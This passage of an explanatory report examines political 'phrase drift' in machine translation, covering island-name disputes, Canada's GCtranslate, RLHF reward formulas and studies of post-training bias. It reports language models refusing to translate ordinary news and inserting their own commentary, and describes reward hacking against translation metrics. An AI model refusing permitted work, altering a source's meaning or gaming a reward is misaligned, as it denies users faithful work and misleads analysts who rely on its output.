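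The subtitle is nevertheless hard to classify as an error. "Diaoyu" is the usual name in Chinese, so anyone who thinks a translation should read like an original could defend it. But "Senkaku" is the name the Japanese government uses, and the subtitles made NHK appear to use China's. Reproducing the Japanese name in Chinese characters (尖阁诸岛) would have been faithful but not neutral, because many Chinese readers would take it as support for Japan's claim. The system replaced one side's term with the other's, as if it had changed "undocumented" to "illegal" in the American court ruling on DACA.

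The system probably treated "Senkaku" and "Diaoyu" as equivalents, as a dictionary might, and used the one more common in Chinese. The translation is unlikely to reflect China's position, because "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" combines the Chinese name with Japan's claim that the islands belong to one of its prefectures, which Chinese state media would hardly write.

The right name also depends on who is speaking. If the English had quoted a Chinese official, the official would probably have said "Diaoyu", and restoring that name would have been correct. Both reported phrases read like NHK's own description, so a glossary entry requiring the Japanese name would have corrected them, but it would also have caused Chinese officials to be misquoted.

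This case can't show whether human feedback in training contributes to such errors. The AI Incident Database's *NHK、地政学的な名称の誤りでAI翻訳サービスを終了* lists the Google Translate API, Google's translation service for other companies' software, among the systems allegedly involved. That doesn't identify the type of model behind the service. The subtitles began in 2020, before chat assistants were common, but Google could have changed the model at any time in the following five years.

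### "Dokdo" and "Takeshima"

The OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* describes a public outcry in South Korea in April 2026, after Google Translate translated "Dokdo" as "Takeshima" and "kimchi" as "paochai", a Chinese dish of pickled vegetables. Dokdo is the Korean name for another group of islands, which South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. It mentions efforts to correct the errors but doesn't identify the languages involved or include a response from Google.

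The target language makes a big difference. "Takeshima" is the usual name in Japanese, so a translation into Japanese that used it would closely resemble the NHK case. In English, familiarity would be a weaker explanation, because "Dokdo" is also common. English also has a name that belongs to neither government, the Liancourt Rocks. A system that wrote "Takeshima" in English would have used neither the speaker's own term nor this more neutral one.

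The kimchi complaint probably concerned translation into Chinese. *Paocai*, as the word is usually spelled, is a general Chinese term for pickled vegetables, and many Chinese speakers also use it for kimchi. If "Takeshima" appeared in a Japanese translation, both translations would be consistent with a system that tends to use the ordinary word in each target language. South Koreans could still reasonably object, because in both cases the ordinary word reflects a neighbouring country's view of something they consider Korean.

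Google Translate is easier to check than live subtitles because anyone can enter the same word again. A useful complaint would record the date, both languages and the full sentence, since the system may translate a name differently on its own than in context. The check has to happen before the developer corrects the name, because later tests will not reproduce the fault.

### Canada's GCtranslate

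The Canadian government has its own AI translation tool, GCtranslate, for public servants who work in English and French. An early version launched at the procurement department in June 2025 and translated more than 60 million words in three months, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). By September, six departments and agencies, including the federal police, had a prototype. The government began deploying the tool government-wide on 30 April 2026. It had translated more than 300 million words by June, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

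MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported in November that the tool had made a large number of errors in its first six months, probably counted from its wider deployment. Separating political wording from ordinary mistakes requires the source text and translation of each error. Slides from the Translation Bureau, the federal government's translation service, give an example of an ordinary mistake, in which the tool translated "bin" as "poubelle", French for a rubbish bin. That is often correct, but not for a storage bin or a person named Bin. If the tool chose the everyday meaning over a rarer one, the cause may resemble that of the shift from neutral wording to familiar political phrases, but "poubelle" doesn't favour either side of a dispute. The case is therefore evidence that a government tool makes translation errors, but it doesn't yet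 show that any of them are political.

A translation service can make many errors even if its error rate is low. At 20 words per sentence, 300 million words is 15 million sentences. If one sentence in 10,000 contained a serious error, there would be 1,500 such sentences. A service this large could also produce hundreds of examples of loaded wording, even if it very rarely replaced neutral wording with familiar political phrases.

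The government's rules also affect which errors come to light. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal text and requires a professional to review high-impact translations. The Translation Bureau considers AI translation appropriate for informal emails, Teams messages and minutes of internal meetings. It lists statutes, regulations, decrees, Cabinet papers and speeches separately. If staff follow these rules, most of the unreviewed output will be office correspondence, which contains few contested political terms, so its error rate would be a poor guide to how the tool translates a decree.

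Canadian public servants are also unusually likely to notice a mistake, since many read both languages. Users who can't read the original would probably complain less about a similar number of errors.

GCtranslate would still be worth testing for phrase drift, because its developers have disclosed more about its training text than most. It learned from the Translation Bureau's collection of 8 billion words, and the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026) describes training on Canadian data and government terminology. Under the probability model, it should therefore favour the familiar phrases of official Canadian prose over those of newspapers, which may protect it from press slogans. But if earlier governments favoured a loaded term for some group or policy, the tool could have learned that term as the normal translation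 and might use it where a new text deliberately avoids it.

### Refusals and rewriting in news translation

The GDELT Project, which monitors news from around the world, relies on machine translation to make foreign coverage searchable. When it tested language models for this work, it observed refusals, changes of tone and added commentary. It does not name the models, and some of its examples paraphrase what a model "might" write. The examples also refer to Joe Biden as the current president, which suggests that the models are now old. The observations are useful mainly as a list of faults to look for.

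The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* reports that some models refused to translate mainstream news articles on the grounds that the stories conflicted with the values of the company that made the model. Refusals were reportedly far more common for coverage of Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's and LGBTQ+ issues, and discrimination. If so, a filter meant to prevent harm would remove reports about the people it was supposed to protect. But the report gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the pattern held across models or came from a few memorable articles. Briakou and colleagues counted refusals and found few in news, though their test texts were not a daily stream of world coverage.

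Refusals can also distort a count of phrase drift. Suppose a model translates 900 of 1,000 articles and adds loaded wording to 18 of the translations, a rate of 2%. If the 100 articles it refused were the ones about religion and discrimination, the count would leave out many of the texts most likely to contain contested terms. Researchers should report refusals by topic along with the rate of drift.

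The changes of tone include "Biden" becoming "US President Biden" and "Bidenomics" becoming "President Biden's economic policies". The GDELT Project worries that such changes could make an attack on the president look neutral or even favourable, which would be softening rather than phrase drift. The first change is small, and its effect depends on the text. A news agency may add the title to identify Biden, but in a hostile speech the bare surname can be part of the insult.

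Commentary that a model adds to a translation comes closer to replacing neutral wording, because it can contain loaded stock phrases. In GDELT's example, a model translates a Russian statement about removing "Nazis" from Ukraine, then adds a sentence calling the claim a false justification for "Russia's unprovoked invasion of Ukraine". "Unprovoked invasion" is a common phrase in Western coverage, and it takes a side even though many people would consider it accurate. But the model translates the original sentence correctly, so the phrase doesn't replace anything. The harm is that an analyst searching the translations could attribute the added sentence to the Kremlin and conclude that it had admitted to lying.

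GDELT contrasts these faults with older translation systems, which it describes as neutral and transparent. Older systems did generally attempt any text, but the ones that Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested made common words more frequent, even without training on human feedback. This finding challenges GDELT's description, but it does not show that older systems produced phrase drift. GDELT attributes the more drastic rewriting to RLHF or safety rules, but it did not compare the same model before and after that training.

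### From complaints to a count

The four tests of phrase drift give a different result for each kind of case:

| Change | Neutral wording available? | More loaded than the source? | Replacement more common? | Recurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Senkaku" to "Diaoyu" | only as a description | switches sides | almost certainly, in Chinese | seen in one broadcast |
| "Dokdo" to "Takeshima" | in English, yes; in Japanese, perhaps only as a description | switches sides | in Japanese, almost certainly | unknown |
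| "Bin" to "poubelle" | yes | no | depends on the intended meaning | unknown |
| "Bidenomics" to "President Biden's economic policies" | source term could be kept | no, milder | probably not | reported without a count |
| Added sentence about an "unprovoked invasion" | yes, by adding nothing | yes | replaces nothing | reported without a count |

None of the reported failures clearly meets all four criteria. The island names come closest, but each source text already used one government's name, so these cases belong in a separate count of translations that replace one government's name with the other's.

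Organisations that run translation services could gather better evidence about such complaints by searching their archives. If NHK kept its subtitles, for example, it could find every English line since 2020 that mentioned the Senkaku Islands and check its Chinese translation. It would need to separate quotations from its own reporting and note when Google changed the model. This would show whether "Diaoyu" appeared once in five years or in most broadcasts about the islands, which nobody can tell from the two phrases an employee happened to notice.

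## Does training on human feedback make it worse?

Few researchers have compared the same language model before and after training on human feedback. That training could make phrase drift worse, because people tend to like familiar wording. It could also reduce drift if the people who rate translations notice lost meaning and give those translations lower scores.

### How a reward changes a probability

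In RLHF, the model that learns to predict people's ratings is called the reward model. The developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn high rewards, without letting it move too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this goal as maximising

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so a small β lets the reward change the model a lot. The "old model" is usually one already trained on example answers, not the base model.

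The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. For two translations of the same source, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(difference / β), where the difference is the first translation's reward minus the second's.

In the decree example, "illegal immigrants" began with a 62.5% share against 37.5% for the neutral wording. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that raters like the familiar phrase enough to give it a reward advantage of 0.5. Training then multiplies its odds by exp(1), and its share rises to about 82%. The other rows add a penalty for the meaning that the phrase loses:

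| What raters reward | Net advantage of the stock phrase | Odds multiplied by | Share of the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither phrase over the other | 0 | 1 | 62.5% |
| familiar wording (+0.5) | 0.5 | 2.72 | 82% |
| familiar wording (+0.5), with a penalty for lost meaning (−0.5) | 0 | 1 | 62.5% |
| familiar wording (+0.5), with a larger penalty (−1) | −0.5 | 0.37 | 38% |

The method is the same in every row, so the result depends on what the raters can see and what they care about. A rater who reads only English cannot tell that the Spanish describes an act rather than a status. A bilingual rater can, but may not think the difference deserves a penalty.

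A smaller β exaggerates the raters' preferences. At β = 0.25, the stock phrase's share would be 92% in the second row and 18% in the last.

The formula assumes perfectly optimised training, which real training does not achieve. A model also uses the same parameters for every task, so feedback on chat answers can change its translations even if nobody rated a translation.

### Do raters prefer familiar wording?

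There is fairly good evidence that human raters prefer predictable text, although none of it comes from translation. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used chatbot answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. This held for both of the base models they used to measure predictability. They measured it per token (a word or word fragment), so the result doesn't simply reflect a taste for short answers.

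The paper models raters' taste for familiar wording as an extra reward of α × log(old probability), and estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. In the formula, this reward raises the old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, which squares the odds. The stock phrase's share in the decree would then rise from 62.5% to 74%, the same change as halving the temperature would produce.

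Raters with this bias strengthen whichever translation the model already favours, so they can also help the neutral wording. In the earlier variant where the stock phrase is only twice as common in legal prose, the neutral phrase starts at 60%, and squaring the odds raises it to 69%.

That reasoning assumes that raters consider the source when judging what is familiar. Raters who read only the English may instead respond to how common the English phrase is in general, which is the prior p(y). Their preference would then raise only the prior's weight λ, from 1 to 1 + α/β. With α equal to β, the stock phrase's share becomes 89% in the original example. In legal prose it rises from 40% to 57%, overtaking the neutral phrase. If this is right, it matters a great deal whether raters can read the source, but this is still a prediction because Zhang and colleagues did not study translation.

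One proposed remedy is to ask a model for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. So post-training seems to hide many alternatives without erasing them. A user who asked for five translations of the decree, with probabilities, might well see the neutral wording among them.

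In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The word "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, though the lower figure represents only one or two occurrences.

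They then showed people pairs of abstracts of about the same length, one of which had more of the words that the post-trained model uses especially often. They recruited 400 participants in Africa and Southeast Asia because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After discarding careless responses, they found that participants picked the abstract with more of those words in 52.4% of the 4,039 remaining choices.

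That preference is small, but training can enlarge it. In the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. If "illegal immigrants" had the same advantage, its share would rise from 62.5% to 67% at β = 0.5, and to 81% at β = 0.1.

However, the base model did not often use "nuanced" or "underscore". If feedback is responsible for them, it made uncommon words frequent as well as amplifying common wording. A phrase that became frequent in this way might be loaded without being common in the target language, and so would fail one of the tests for phrase drift. The two Llama versions also differ in other parts of post-training, which Juzek and Ward consider less likely causes but do not rule out.

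The reward model can also be a source of bias, because the language model learns from it and not directly from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the choices of models trained to predict human preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of its tests, and suggests that RLHF enlarges small quirks in the preference data. A reward model could therefore favour a stock phrase more strongly than the raters did.

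Replacing people with a model judge may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. If so, a judge's preference for familiar phrases comes mostly from its original training, and a developer who uses such a judge passes that preference on to the model being trained.

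Hardly any of this research separates preference training from the rest of post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises one exception, an experiment by Liu. Training on example answers preserved the variety of a model's output, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model, reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. However, Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on examples can also limit variety.

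### Party speeches before and after post-training

Lerner and Yvon's 2026 study of perplexity is the closest thing to a before-and-after test on political texts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The study compared five base models with their post-trained versions, which had translated European Parliament speeches in the researchers' earlier study.

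Each model processed the test speeches in 21 languages. Speeches by the Socialists and the People's Party had the lowest perplexity in every model, and those by members outside the groups had the highest, tied with the Conservatives in one case. Post-training hardly changed the order. Across the eight groups, the correlation between a base model's perplexities and those of its post-trained version was 0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the others.

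The results for party programmes were similar. The researchers ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means that a family's texts were the easiest to predict in every language. Nationalist and radical-right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8 in all ten models, and social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3. One change occurred in Gemma, where conservatives rose from 2.5 to 3.1 after post-training and slightly overtook the social democrats.

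Lerner and Yvon conclude that unequal treatment of parties comes from the original training and that post-training hardly affects it. The correlations support the claim about the order of the groups, but not a claim about the size of the gaps. If post-training doubled every gap, the correlation would still be 1. The ratio between the highest and lowest perplexity shows what happened to the size:

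| Model | Base model, lowest to highest | Ratio | Post-trained, lowest to highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 36.5 to 45.1 | 1.24 | 153.1 to 210.5 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 to 21.3 | 1.24 | 30.5 to 39.2 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 to 17.2 | 1.21 | 21.5 to 26.8 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1 to 30.8 | 1.23 | 29.8 to 36.9 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7 to 21.7 | 1.23 | 20.4 to 25.2 | 1.24 |

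The ratio rises in all five pairs, so post-training may have made the inequality somewhat worse. But the rise is clear only for Gemma and the two Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-70B, it is small enough to come from rounding in the published figures.

Even Gemma's rise depends on how it is measured. Post-training made every group's speeches less predictable to Gemma, roughly quadrupling its perplexity. Perplexity can also be converted to bits, the amount of information needed to encode a text. On that scale, the gap between groups barely changed. The least predictable group's speeches needed 5.9% more bits per token than the most predictable group's before post-training and 6.3% more after it.

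Lerner and Yvon also compared translation quality with perplexity, which here measures how improbable the official translation was under each model, given the source text. Groups with more improbable official translations tended to have worse translation scores, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.83 for sBLEU and from −0.64 to −0.95 for COMET. With only eight groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and most of the sBLEU figures fall short.

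The base models' perplexities predicted these scores about as well as the post-trained models' did. But the post-trained models produced all the translations, so we can't tell from this study whether post-training made the translations better, worse or more loaded.

Perplexity would also be a poor detector of phrase drift. Suppose human feedback cuts the neutral wording's share in the decree from 37.5% to 18%, as in the second row of the reward table. If the official English text uses the neutral wording and is 100 tokens long, its perplexity rises by only about 0.7%, for example from 20 to 20.15. A model could therefore become half as likely to use the neutral phrase with almost no effect on the study's averages.

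### Choosing between countries

A second comparison of models before and after post-training reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three pairs from Western developers and four from Chinese ones.

The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two unnamed countries. In one, a military aircraft enters a neighbour's airspace and the neighbour shoots it down. They filled in the names of real countries, using 28 pairs, and asked the model which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They swapped the order of the countries to cancel any preference for the first one, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. The main analysis uses the 31 accounts where the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

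The researchers measured preference in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which was trained heavily on Chinese text, scored −0.15 on questions involving China, which is not significantly different from 0. After Alibaba's post-training turned it into an assistant, the model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

All three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven shifted towards their developer's side. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly away from China. This pattern could be due to chance. If each shift were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 3.2%.

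Most of the Chinese models also finished far from Qwen's score. Baichuan finished at +0.17 and GLM at −0.10, both close to neutral. GLM's base version had an unusual score of −1.47 and may already have had some post-training. Without GLM, five of six models fit the pattern, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance 22% of the time.

A base model may also have a preference that this kind of question fails to reveal, because base models learn to continue text, not to answer multiple-choice questions. The base version of Mistral put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its score means little. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes expose an existing preference instead of creating one. Qwen is the best evidence against that explanation, since its base version almost always answered A or B and still showed no preference, though it may still have a hidden one.

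The format of the question also affects post-trained models. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84, while Google's Gemma moved further from zero, from −1.01 to −4.65. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible roughly halved its preference. A forced choice is therefore an unreliable guide to how a model would word a paragraph, let alone a translation.

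The researchers also asked the questions in French and Chinese, using accounts translated by the model Claude. The Chinese translations followed the style of the state news agency Xinhua. They could contain phrase drift, because official Chinese news uses many stock phrases that a neutral English account does not call for. This would make it hard to separate the effect of the Chinese language from the effect of Xinhua's wording. The main results are not affected, because they come from the English prompts. The Chinese prompts had no consistent effect. They moved five post-trained models towards China and two away, and the average shift was not clearly different from the one in the base models.

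### Why the two studies disagree

Lerner and Yvon trace political bias to the original training, while Bladon and Bent trace it to post-training. Both can be right about what they measured. A model's perplexity on a party's speeches depends on thousands of ordinary words, most of them unrelated to the party's politics, whereas its answer to a forced choice depends on a single letter. A developer can teach a model which letter to pick without greatly changing how it predicts a speech about fisheries. Lerner and Yvon themselves note that it is easy to train a model to give a particular answer to a particular question.

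The subjects differ as well. A developer may have a commercial or legal reason to care how its model portrays China, but probably has none to care how it portrays the Eurosceptic right in 2011. Original training can also affect how a model portrays countries. Waight and colleagues made a Llama model more favourable to China by training it on scripted news.

Phrase drift falls somewhere between the two measures. It is more like the forced choice in that it affects a few words in a long text, but a source text constrains those words, while no source text constrained the answers to the questions about disputes. Neither study counted phrases in translations or separated human feedback from training on example answers, safety training, or the choice of data for any of these. The "humans" in Bladon and Bent's title may therefore be the people who wrote or selected the examples.

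### Rewards designed for translation

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve translation itself. The reward usually comes from an automatic metric. If that metric was trained on human ratings, people's judgements influence the training indirectly. The main danger is reward hacking, which *RIVAL* (2025) describes as exploiting flaws in the reward signal instead of achieving the real goal.

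Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show how large those flaws can be. They studied MetricX, a leading metric that can score a translation without a reference, from 0 for a perfect translation to −25 for the worst. In one example, a Chinese translation of a sentence about safety in gymnastics added a clause saying that athletes could then concentrate on training and competition. MetricX took off only 2.05 points. It took off 2.36 for a translation into Korean, the wrong language, and 3.08 for an output that merely reworded the English. When the researchers used such scores as the reward, training amplified the faults, and for some languages the model learned to repeat the source text.

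An invented clause about training is harmless, but a metric that misses it could also miss the added sentence about an "unprovoked invasion" that GDELT describes. Training a model on that metric would do little to discourage such additions.

To fix this, the researchers added two checks. One gives the lowest score to any output in the wrong language. The other matches words in the source with words in the translation and lowers the score for unmatched words on either side, which penalises both additions and omissions. With these checks, training improved all three models they tested. One of them, which covers about 100 languages, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 when a separate model scored its translations.

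The word check would probably catch "illegal immigrants" in the decree because the phrase is so much shorter than the Spanish, not because it is politically loaded. The Spanish phrase and the neutral English have seven words each, which match almost one for one, so the neutral English would score near 1. "Illegal immigrants" has only two words, so at least five Spanish words may go unmatched. If both English words match, the score is 0.44. The penalty would be smaller over a whole sentence, though still noticeable. Stock phrases are often shorter than the source, but "persons who infiltrated the country without authorisation" is loaded and has seven words, all of which would probably match, so the check would probably miss it.

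*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a reward that weights two scores equally. One is the quality metric COMET-Kiwi. The other, LaBSE, compares the meaning of the source and the translation, and is meant to prevent "fluent but unfaithful translations". The two scores had a correlation of only 0.53 over 5,060 translations, so they partly measure different things. But LaBSE compares meaning using vectors, so it could still miss a loaded phrase.

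TranslateGemma is the most relevant commercial example because one of its rewards penalises wording that does not sound native. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the judge of naturalness was a version of the model in training, and its penalties applied only to the words it marked, not to the whole translation. If the judge marked "persons who entered the country without authorisation" as stiff, the penalty would fall on the wording that keeps the decree neutral. However, the judge was instructed not to penalise stiffness that came from the source. Official Spanish is stiff too, so a good judge should not penalise the phrase.

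Professional translators then marked errors in the output for ten language pairs. In seven of them, the largest TranslateGemma had a lower error score than Gemma 3, the general model it started from. From English into Marathi, for example, the score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. Scores for the two pairs into German were about equal. From Japanese into English, the score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the new model mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds. Mistranslated names matter in political texts, where the name of an island or a territory may be disputed.

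These results are evidence that rewarding naturalness doesn't have to ruin faithfulness, although Flamich and colleagues proved that the best systems face a trade-off between the two. The results don't isolate the effect of the naturalness reward, because Google compared the finished model with Gemma 3, which had its own post-training, and did not report a version trained without the naturalness judge.

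### Literal examples and natural rewards

Training on example translations can have the opposite effect, making the wording too literal. For *Lost in Literalism*, expert translators examined 500 passages from a widely used set of training translations. In 40% of the English–Chinese passages and 34% of the German–English ones, more than a fifth of the text was too literal or otherwise unnatural.

The base model underlying a chat model has already learned more natural wording. When GPT-4 was asked to polish its own translations, the share with serious unnaturalness fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for a natural translation from the start did not help. In one German example, polishing changed "gain more quality of life" to "improve the quality of life". Llama-3.1-8B gave the first phrase a perplexity of 620.5 and the second 27.6.

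The change is an improvement, but also a small, harmless case of a familiar phrase replacing a literal one. The researchers recommend using a language model to polish training translations or to filter out those to which it assigns a low probability. Both methods made translations more natural in their tests. If applied to decrees, the same filter might discard an accurate example with "persons who entered the country without authorisation" and keep one with "illegal immigrants", because it scores the English without comparing it with the source.

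Not every model assigns a higher probability to natural wording. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* compared human translations with literal machine translations of the same sentences. Most of the models tested gave the machine version the higher probability in most cases. The model that most often favoured the human version, a post-trained Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, did so in only 58% of cases. The preference for idiomatic phrases may therefore be weaker in languages other than English, where models are trained on less original text and perhaps more machine translation.

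### Testing one model at several stages

The missing experiment is to have one model translate the same texts at each stage of its training. Bladon and Bent recommend OLMo, an open model with public versions from successive stages, for this kind of work. The experiment could include the base version, since a base model will translate if the prompt gives the name of the source language, the source text, and then the name of the target language. Lerner and Yvon already use such a prompt to measure perplexity.

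Researchers would run the direct test of phrase drift on each version of the model, using neutral Spanish passages and matching loaded ones. If "illegal immigrants" appeared in 5% of the base model's translations of the neutral passages, 4% after training on examples and 12% after preference training, human feedback would be the likely cause of the increase. Equal rates across all versions would suggest that the phrase came from the original training text. Translations of the loaded passages would show whether preference training also made the model soften loaded wording.

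To find out whether the raters matter, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of translations, with raters seeing the Spanish source for one copy and only the English for the other. The formula predicts more phrase drift in the second copy, as long as the raters who can read the Spanish care about what the stock phrase leaves out.
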